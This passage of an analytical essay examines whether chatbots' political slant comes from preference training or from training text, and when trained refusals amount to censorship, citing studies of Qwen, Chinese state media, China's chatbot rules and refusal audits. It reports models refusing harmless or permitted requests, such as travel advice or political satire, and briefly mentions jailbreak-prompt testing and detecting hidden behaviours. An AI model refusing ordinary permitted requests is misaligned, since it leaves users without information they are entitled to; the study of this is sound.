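$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)$ is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce, $q(s)$ is the target share, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the target counts. Take the model that voices view A 99.6% of the time, and set an equal target for A and B. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, A's share falls to 94%, and with $\alpha$ at 0.75 it falls to 80%, the original division among annotators. Among the answers that express a given view, the model keeps the preferences that RLHF gave it.

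This method gives up some of the reward that training would otherwise achieve, and it requires two AI judges, one to pick out the relevant prompts and another to rate the stance of each answer. In preliminary tests in two settings, it moved a small Llama model closer to its target on one spectrum while training rewarded the model on another. The method does not reduce the developer's power, though, because a developer that can set the target at 50% can also set it at 2%. Users would therefore need to know the target before they could object to it.

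Siththaranjan and colleagues would preserve disagreement earlier, in the reward model. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, so a developer can see where people's standards diverge. They tested it on Anthropic's early comparisons, which mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. When they scored each answer by the low end of its range, the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Scoring this way is worthwhile for safety, but it could increase conformity on contested opinions because it lowers the score of any answer that people disagree about.

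Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased the measured diversity of models' answers. Karouzos and colleagues doubt that anyone can fix the problem after training, but the intervention they tested was switching off a model's reasoning, which restored almost no diversity. Prompting probably works as long as the model can still produce the missing views. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that prompting fails once training has gone far enough.

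Personalised models would avoid the need for a single mix of views, but they have to learn what each user values, often from a few hints in a conversation. A user who mentions being vegan presumably wants recipes without meat, but one who mentions going to church has not asked for a conservative answer about abortion. A model that gives one is showing the kind of deference that Gupta and colleagues measured, rather than personalising its answer.

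## Whether the slant comes from preference training or from the training text

Experiments like those of Dierking and colleagues show that preference training can give a model a slant, a consistent tilt towards one side of a dispute, but they do not show where the slant in any released chatbot came from. A language model learns from trillions of words of text, including many opinions, before anyone compares its answers. If a chatbot favours open borders because most of the political text it learned from does, preference training did not install that view, and a critic who calls preference training an instrument of control is blaming the wrong stage of training.

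The critic's argument therefore depends on the causal premise that the model would have little or none of the slant if the developer had not trained it on those judgements. This premise is easy to overlook because most people see only the finished model.

If the slant comes from the training text, the developer is still partly responsible, since it chose the text, tested the model and released it. But leaving a slant in a model is more like negligence than control, and the developer may have a fair excuse, such as that the slant was hard to find. It no longer has that excuse if it knows about the slant, could easily remove it, and keeps it because it likes the result.

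### Seven models before and after post-training

The most direct test compares a base model with the chat version its developer made from it. Bladon and Bent did this for seven pairs of fairly small open models. Four pairs came from Chinese developers, two from the American companies Meta and Google, and one from Mistral in France.

The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of incidents between two countries, leaving blanks for the countries' names. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model then answers A or B to pick the country that acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the order of the names, put each country in the aggressor's role, and also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should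 switch letters when the question is reversed, so the main analysis used only the 31 scenarios where models usually did switch.

The score comes from the probabilities the model gives to the two letters, and its unit is log-odds:

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

A score of zero means no preference between the two countries, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it. The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

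Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side, if a move against China counts as the Western side. The three Western models moved against China by between 0.72 and 2.04. The Chinese models varied more:

| Developer | Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Zhipu | GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
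| 01.AI | Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi moved the other way.

Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also counts the size of each shift gives 3.2%, but Qwen accounts for more than a third of the combined shift. Two of the six shifts are also doubtful. GLM's base model behaved unlike the others, and Bladon and Bent suspect it had already learned from instruction-style data. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, so its score describes almost none of what it would write. Without those two models, the count is four out of five, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 38% of the time.

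The evidence of a slant in Qwen itself is stronger. Its preference persisted across three rewordings of the question, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced it by between a third and just over a half. Qwen also favored invented countries with Chinese-sounding names, rating Zhaodong highest and English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so it was not simply recalling facts about the real China. But when Qwen had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its choices were almost even, because it tended to pick option B regardless of the country. The log-odds at that point were still positive, but only +0.84. A user who reads Qwen's written answers would probably notice much less bias than the headline figure implies.

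*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It describes training Qwen 2.5's base model to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The two models' activity then also matched on other subjects, but it diverged on politically sensitive topics about China, the kind on which Pan and Xu have documented censorship. The same procedure produced no such gap in a pair of Llama 2 models. Post-training had therefore changed something specific to those topics in Qwen, though the comparison cannot show that anyone intended this.

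### Which part of post-training

None of this isolates the effect of RLHF, which is only one part of post-training. The developers in Bladon and Bent's study disclose too little for anyone to separate that effect from those of the other parts.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, could separate the effects of preference training from those of the training text because they trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves. They put 550 value-laden questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, to versions saved during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the models' answers came from imitating example answers, and it came early. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral on immigration.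 When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration. The people who made these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

Preference training on two popular public datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Most of the shifts Bhatia and colleagues report for three topics were under 15 points, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to the datasets' answer pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually differed in style and seldom in stance. They then made new pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. With these, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way, but moved it only partway toward opposition when the pairs rewarded that stance.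 PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, barely moved the model in either direction unless the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

A developer who wants to give a model a slant through preference training therefore has to put the slant into the preference pairs. If nobody has done so, a critic who finds a slant in a chat model should probably look at the example answers before blaming the annotators' comparisons.

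Deliberately one-sided data does produce a slant, though. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and trained base models on mixtures of the two parties' answers. On the questions covered in training, every sequence of methods they tried exaggerated the imbalance, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers tended to give them even more often than they appeared in the mixture. The leaning also spread, more weakly, to questions outside the training data. Having the model reason before it answered removed most of the exaggeration but not the leaning.

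The researchers also tried to undo the slant. Another round of imitation training on a roughly balanced mixture returned the model to neutral, whatever its starting position. DPO on a balanced mixture barely moved it, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to neutral. A developer who discovers a slant therefore can't assume that balanced comparisons will remove it. But the experiments also suggest that the right examples can, at least in small models answering multiple-choice questions, so developers have less excuse for leaving it in.

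### Politics already in the text

The evidence on domestic politics points further back, to the text base models are trained on. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose developers publish their training text. They used language models to classify large samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the documents used to train the base models were political, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A smaller share of OLMo 3's post-training data was political, but that share leaned further left, with left-to-right ratios of 6.3 to one in the example answers and 4.5 to one in the DPO pairs.

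The researchers then compared the stances of the text and the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the text, they measured the balance between documents supporting and opposing a policy. For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as one calling for free childcare at least three days a week. They gave a model 72 versions of each statement, 30 times per version, and recorded how consistently it agreed or disagreed.

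The two sets of stances correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model, rose to 0.96 after imitation, and was 0.93 after DPO. The base model leaned the same way as the later versions, but less firmly, and its stance on two of the eight issues was not statistically significant. Pythia was the exception, with a correlation of 0.66 that could be due to chance, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

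This counts against the popular story that left-leaning annotators gave a neutral model its politics. It is weaker evidence that post-training added little, which Ceron and colleagues infer from the small rise in correlation after the base stage. A model could double the strength of every stance without changing the correlation. The stances in the four collections of text used to train base models also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match almost any of them, including ones it was not trained on. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown causation, which would require changing the training text and retraining the model.

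A base model's politics can also look different when it isn't forced to agree or disagree. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model took up partisan voices from both sides, calling abortion access a right in one completion and Medicare for All a disaster in another. The chat version answered the political prompts with balanced summaries. Here post-training suppressed the partisanship the model had inherited.

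Tam suggests that the left-wing lean other researchers have found in finished models may come from the format of the test. The test makes a model choose a side when it would normally list arguments for both, and that choice may not match its answers to open-ended questions. The same could be true of audits of current chatbots. Tam's explanation is plausible, but Tam did not put both forced-choice and open-ended questions to the same model. The format alone also would not easily explain why the lean follows the training text as closely as Ceron and colleagues found.

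The evidence that a slant comes from training text is strongest for social stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models on pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for the stereotyped sentence rose most sharply in the first 7% of the initial training, and later stages changed it little overall. However, the test measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence, and a chat model may assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence and still not write it to a user.

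### State media as a source

Training text can also carry the slant of an institution unconnected to the developer. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies on how governments influence models by controlling the press.

The researchers first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They compared five-word sequences and matched 3.1 million Chinese documents either to state-scripted news or to articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share reached 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

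Commercial developers keep their training text private, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web. They could have learned the phrases from sites other than official ones. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart describes how the same wording passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the ordinary web. A filter that blocked state media by web address would miss much of this text.

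The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B on scripted news, other state-controlled news, or general Chinese web text. They asked the models about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared the answers with those of a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions but not on the extra text. If the extra text made no difference, each model would give the more favourable answer half the time. With Chinese prompts, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted documents gave the more favourable answer in roughly 80% of comparisons.

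The companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made the model more favourable to China. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then the general web. This ranking matters more than the 80%, because some of the change came from giving Llama more Chinese text of any kind, and only the differences between the collections reflect what the state had written. The effect also spread to prompts in other languages, most strongly in languages with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

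This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text and the answers changed as a result. It probably overstates the documents' effect in ordinary training, where they are scattered among billions of others rather than concentrated at the end. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

Two further studies audited commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons about China, and found no meaningful difference on other subjects. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked. The team has since repeated the audit on current models, and every one was still more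 favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese.

The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government when prompted in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect the pattern is a by-product of how developers train models rather than a direct attempt at manipulation.

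An audit cannot rule out that OpenAI's post-training differed between Chinese and English. But it is hard to see why an American company would teach its model to flatter the Chinese government, and mainly in Chinese. If the training text is responsible, GPT-3.5 had a slant that its developer never chose and that a foreign government had helped to create. That would still be a form of institutional control over what users read, but a state would be exercising it through the press.

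### How far the findings fit together

Waight and colleagues appear to disagree with Bladon and Bent. If training on Chinese state media makes models favour China, the base version of Qwen should have favoured China too, because it was trained mostly on Chinese text, but it didn't.

All seven base models that Bladon and Bent tested scored higher on China when prompted in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the language made no difference, all seven would shift that way about once in 128 tries. The chat versions did not shift reliably more than the base models. So the effect of the prompt's language seems to come from the training text, as Waight and colleagues would predict, while Qwen's large preference in English appeared only after post-training. The shifts in the base models are small, though, and another language model translated the scenarios, which may have added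 its own slant.

The two studies also covered different topics. Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and institutions, which state newspapers write about constantly. Bladon and Bent used invented incidents and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. A model could learn from the press how to describe the Communist Party without learning whom to blame when a fictional aircraft strays over a border. People also write a great deal online about taxes and migration, which may be why base models already show domestic left–right stances but mostly do not show geopolitical favour.

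The base models may also have had preferences that the test did not bring out. A base model's partisan voices may cancel out in a forced choice if it can write in several, as Llama's did. Bladon and Bent concede that post-training may sometimes have made an existing bias measurable instead of creating it. This is less likely for Qwen than for Mistral, because Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on A or B and so was at least responding to the question.

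Preference training can also pass on values from the training text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it was built from. They had ten public reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave them to words about achievement and independence. In one case a developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, so the annotators' choices cannot explain why the Gemma version still gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

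Post-training can also shape the training text of later models when a base model learns from text that earlier chatbots wrote, as GPT-6 Astra did. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's answers picked up the other model's political leaning even when none of the examples asked for an opinion. A slant that seems to come from the web may therefore have begun in an older model's post-training.

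### What would settle it

Bladon and Bent call for developers to release a version of the model from each stage of training, as the makers of OLMo do. Researchers could then ask every version the same questions and see when a slant appears. This method already works for other traits. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* used it to trace one model's preference for harmless options to the DPO stage. The questions would have to include both open-ended and forced-choice ones, so that the format did not create or hide the slant.

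Saved versions of a model show when a slant appears, but a slant that appears after DPO might still depend on the base model. Swapping instruction data between base models can test this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports such an experiment on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. After the swap, the models overwhelmingly kept their original biases.

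A political version would train two copies of each base model, Qwen's and Llama's, one with Alibaba's post-training and one with Meta's. If both models favoured China after Alibaba's post-training and neither did after Meta's, the slant would come from post-training. If Qwen favoured China whichever post-training it received, the slant would come from the training text. To isolate the effect of preference training, the researchers would keep the example answers fixed and change only the preference pairs. Alibaba and Meta would have to share the data for these tests.

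Even then, the experiment would not show whether anyone intended the slant. Alibaba's data might favour China because a manager or an official asked for it, or because annotators who live in China judged incidents as their neighbours would. Outsiders would need to see the annotators' instructions to tell these apart.

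## When a trained refusal counts as censorship

Intention also matters to whether a model's refusals count as censorship, as does the definition of the word. People call it censorship when a ministry orders a newspaper to drop a story, and some now say the same of a chatbot that won't explain how to pick a lock.

### Broad and narrow definitions

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel define censorship very broadly, as "any intentional suppression of certain content from an information system" by a state or a company. Content moderation, safety measures and campaigns against fake news all fit this definition. People use different names for these practices depending on the content and who is talking, but the technical means are much the same.

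Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, use a much narrower definition: "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". It reflects how authoritarian governments now tend to leave censorship to companies and punish those that do it badly. On this definition, a company that restricts its model for its own reasons is not censoring, even when the subject is political. Read literally, the definition would also cover a law against giving out bomb recipes, but Pan and Xu apply it to politics.

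*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) defines censorship as a refusal caused by the political sensitivity of the user's request, regardless of who ordered the refusal. Such refusals often result from outside rules or pressure. The paper calls this hard censorship and does not examine soft censorship, in which a model answers but rewrites history or omits awkward facts.

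The definitions agree on few cases:

| Case | Wang and Göksel | Pan and Xu | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company decides that its model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb | Censorship | Not censorship | Not censorship |
| Chinese law leads a company to make its model refuse questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989 | Censorship | Censorship | Censorship |
| A company decides by itself that its model should refuse questions about an election | Censorship | Not censorship | Censorship |
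| Chinese law leads a company to make its model give a false account of a dissident | Censorship | Censorship | Soft censorship, which they do not study |
| A model knows nothing about a protest because censors had deleted the posts about it before training | Not censorship by the developer | Not censorship by the developer | Not censorship unless the model refuses |

According to Wang and Göksel, the election case occurred in the months before the 2024 US presidential election, when OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures, such as registration and polling places. OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid misinforming voters, but the instruction is still censorship under two of the three definitions.

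Yadav and colleagues also tried to separate censorship from safety by experiment. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld, and half from questions that are sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then reduced each prompt to its topic and asked the models only whether they could answer questions about it. Nobody can do much harm with the reply, so the researchers count a refusal at this point as censorship. If $R_r$ is the share of the original prompts that a model refuses, and $R_c$ is the share of the bare questions that it refuses, then

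$$S = 1 - \frac{R_c}{R_r}$$

measures how far refusals fall once the provocative wording has gone. A model that refuses 40% of the prompts and 10% of the bare questions has an $S$ of 0.75. The researchers concluded that most of the seven models they tested engaged in some censorship.

This test is good at finding refusals that are hard to justify on safety grounds, but it does not identify the motive behind them. A cautious model may refuse a harmless question because it names a terrorist group. Yadav and colleagues themselves describe political censorship as a kind of over-refusal, and over-refusal can be a mistake.

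### The argument that all alignment is censorship

Wang and Göksel go further than their definition and claim that all AI alignment is censorship. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When a state or a company intentionally suppresses content in an information system, that is censorship.
2. A language model is an information system.
3. Alignment makes some of a model's outputs more likely and others less likely.
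4. To make an output less likely is to suppress its content.
5. Companies do this intentionally, and governments influence how they do it.

Preference training reweights the answers a model can give, so the claim about how alignment works is correct, at least for training. But making an answer less likely does not necessarily suppress it. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising any of them lowers others. Training a model to add correctly makes wrong sums less likely. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions, it made the model less likely to reply with a list of further questions. If these changes count as suppression, so does every kind of training, and no company could build a model without engaging in censorship.

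Wang and Göksel could instead say that content is suppressed only when users can no longer readily get it from the model. This is closer to the usual meaning of "suppressed", but it would make their claim about "all" alignment false, because much of alignment does not suppress content in this sense. They come close to admitting this when they write that post-training is necessary to make a model's outputs meaningful and commercially viable. The weaker claim that trained refusals are censorship in their sense still holds, because the developer intends the model to withhold the content.

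Calling a trained refusal censorship does not show that it is wrong. Wang and Göksel grant that "censorship isn't always inherently objectionable", and they regard the boundaries of acceptable speech as a political question. Critics of a particular refusal therefore need a further reason to condemn it, for example that the public has a right to the information or that the company hid its decision. Readers may not notice when that reason is missing, because people ordinarily use "censorship" as an accusation.

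Their best reason for using the word "censorship" is that "alignment" sounds like praise. They think it directs attention to the dangers of powerful models and malicious users, and away from the developers and governments that control the models. They ask readers to imagine a social media company describing its moderation as alignment with universal human values. The comparison is fair and gives good reason to distrust the word "alignment", but weaker reason to replace it with a word that covers both refusing to provide bomb recipes and refusing to discuss massacres. Their practical proposals, which include standard transparency reports and a way to appeal against what a model withholds, would be just as sensible without calling refusals censorship.

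The broad definition does have one clear advantage over Pan and Xu's in that it covers private power. If an owner kept a chatbot from criticising his own businesses, most people would call that censorship, even with no government involved.

### Whether a refusal silences anyone

A censor typically stops a speaker from reaching an audience. If a chatbot refuses to write a protest flyer, the user can still write one, print it and hand it out. On this view, the model has only withheld its help, like a copywriter who turns down a job, and has not silenced the user.

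That reply is more convincing when the user wants a flyer written than when the user wants facts. If someone asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, a refusal can deprive them of information even if it leaves them free to speak. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) appeals to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty under which freedom of expression includes the right to seek and receive information as well as to impart it.

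How much users lose from a refusal depends on what they already know. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed users may ask a sensitive question just to test the model, and they learn little from the answer either way. People who turn to a chatbot for basic background lose more, and they may not realise it. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong, a political reason that a tourist would be unlikely to guess.

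Whether a refusal counts as censorship also depends on whether users can ask another chatbot. That is much harder in China, where the government began blocking access to ChatGPT in February 2023. Even in an open market, hundreds of products may run on the same few models and share their refusals, and users often don't know which model a product runs on.

### Whose speech a model's answer is

A newspaper that declines to print a letter is exercising editorial judgement. If a model's answers are its developer's own speech, a refusal may be the same kind of choice. Wang and Göksel report that, to avoid copyright claims, developers say they produce content rather than host it. This position could expose developers to more liability in the United States, because Section 230, which makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post, may not protect a company from claims over what its own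 model writes.

Developers then have a reason to refuse more than a platform would remove. Wang and Göksel give the example of lock picking, which people freely illustrate on Instagram but which ChatGPT would not explain. If they are right about the incentive, the law can make a model more restrictive without any official asking for a particular refusal. Under their broad definition, this would still be censorship because the company withholds the content on purpose, though it probably would not be under Pan and Xu's, because nobody has ordered it.

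The comparison with a newspaper can be used to defend refusals the company chooses, but not refusals the government imposes. A state that forces a newspaper to drop a story is censoring it, and so is a state that forces a developer to withhold an answer that counts as the developer's speech.

The comparison to a newspaper also fits some answers better than others. If a user asks whether a president has done a good job, the reply may well sound like the company's opinion, so the developer has good reason to have its model abstain. If the user asks for a limerick mocking the president, the model is drafting words for the user to recite or post. In that case the model is more like a printing press than a newspaper, and the developer's claim to editorial freedom is much weaker.

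### China's rules for chatbots

China is the clearest case of censorship because the central government has written its demands down. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China.

Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause prohibits content that advocates terrorism or promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Democracies also restrict some of this second group. A single legal duty therefore requires Chinese developers to keep their models from producing both terrorist propaganda and content that harms the nation's image.

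Several articles of the Measures directly require developers to give annotators clear rules that comply with the Measures, and to train them to be more aware of the law. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the annotation rules. Article 9 makes companies responsible as producers of the content, so treating a model's answers as the company's own speech here makes the company answerable to the censor.

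Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. According to Pan and Xu, 238 generative AI services completed this process in 2024. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and companies that commit crimes can be prosecuted. Pan and Xu also cite a 2025 campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

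Developers in China have to show that their models refuse certain questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the process said that a company had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave safe answers. The company also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

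*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and sets test methods and minimum scores for AI models. The developer keeps at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and assessors draw at least 300 from each set. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. In a separate test, at least 90% of its answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard lists reinforcement learning as one way to fix a model that causes problems. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

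The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model has to give acceptable answers to these, so a developer can't pass by training it to change the subject whenever China comes up. Users will find censorship in an answer harder to recognise than a refusal, and counting refusals will miss this part of Chinese censorship.

The list of risks also mixes inciting subversion with sex discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a developer that reports a high safety score in China may have protected its users, its government or both. It is unclear how strictly officials apply these measures. CSET, the American research centre that published an English translation, questions how enforceable the stricter ones are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

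### Filters that do not trust the model

Much of the visible censorship in Chinese chatbots comes from filters outside the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asked each service every version five times, and recorded the data passing between the service and their browser.

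The data the services sent often contained more than the screen displayed. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the service sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, and the page then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. All five services had filters that could stop both questions before the model answered and answers on their way to the user. Three also blocked some replies after searching the web. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, while Doubao blocked only 14.

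In every service except Baidu's, if the filter on questions stopped a question once, it almost always stopped it on all five tries. Filters on answers were much less consistent, because a model words its answer differently each time. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to some version of a question, the block recurred on every try in only 29.

Ablove and colleagues also found short refusals that the models had apparently generated themselves, probably as a result of training. Questions that drew such refusals did so in only about three out of five tries. The effects of training were also inconsistent in subtler ways. When asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, Qwen gave the publicly reported reasons four times and once described the change as a normal rotation of officials.

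DeepSeek's filters blocked a question or an answer 230 times, while the model gave 36 trained refusals. This comparison understates the effect of training, because the model cannot refuse a question that a filter has already blocked. But it fits the researchers' explanation that DeepSeek uses filters because training is too unreliable for a company facing strict legal penalties. A critic who cites DeepSeek's vanishing answers as an effect of preference training is therefore describing the filters.

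Training still plays some part. The Chinese rules require it, and the comparison of Qwen's base and chat models found that post-training changed something specific to sensitive Chinese topics.

### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in about 100 separate conversations, then counted refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot".

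When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

The Chinese and American models differed less clearly in accuracy. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but Baichuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be deliberate misinformation, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that it could also be an ordinary hallucination by a model trained on little text about him.

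The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models has several possible innocent explanations. One is that Chinese models may have learned from Chinese text in which these subjects hardly appear. If that were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

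Chinese developers might also have less money or different customers, and so build models that refuse more often in general. To test this, the researchers looked at the 30 less sensitive questions among the 145, which they had chosen by their own judgement and then checked on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A model that was weak or overcautious in general should have refused them about as often as the rest.

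These checks make a general lack of ability an unlikely explanation, but they are weaker evidence against gaps in the training text. Censors remove sensitive material and leave the rest, so a model trained on what remains would struggle with the same questions that Pan and Xu call sensitive. Their keywords for a refusal also included "I do not know", which a model might truthfully say. The comparison between languages helps, but it can't rule out that gaps in the text explain part of the result.

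Pan and Xu warn that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This timing suggests that regulation may have played a part, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic background may have made its developers less inclined to censor it.

The Chinese government has published its demands and described how companies changed their systems to meet them, and Ablove and colleagues found filters that do what the rules require. Together with Pan and Xu's results, this is strong evidence of censorship under every definition in the table, though it doesn't show why a particular model refused a particular question.

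### Refusals to criticise foreign governments

American models are a harder case. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six developers. One model was Meta's, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. For comparison, it chose Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, three yes-or-no opinions, and two pieces about violence against the target. It made every request five times and collected 13,524 usable answers.

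All the requests were in English and came from Australia, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The Board switched off those services' own safety filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. This makes the audit a better guide to the effects of training than a test of a consumer chatbot.

Overall, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models, as the figures for eight of the ten show:

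| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

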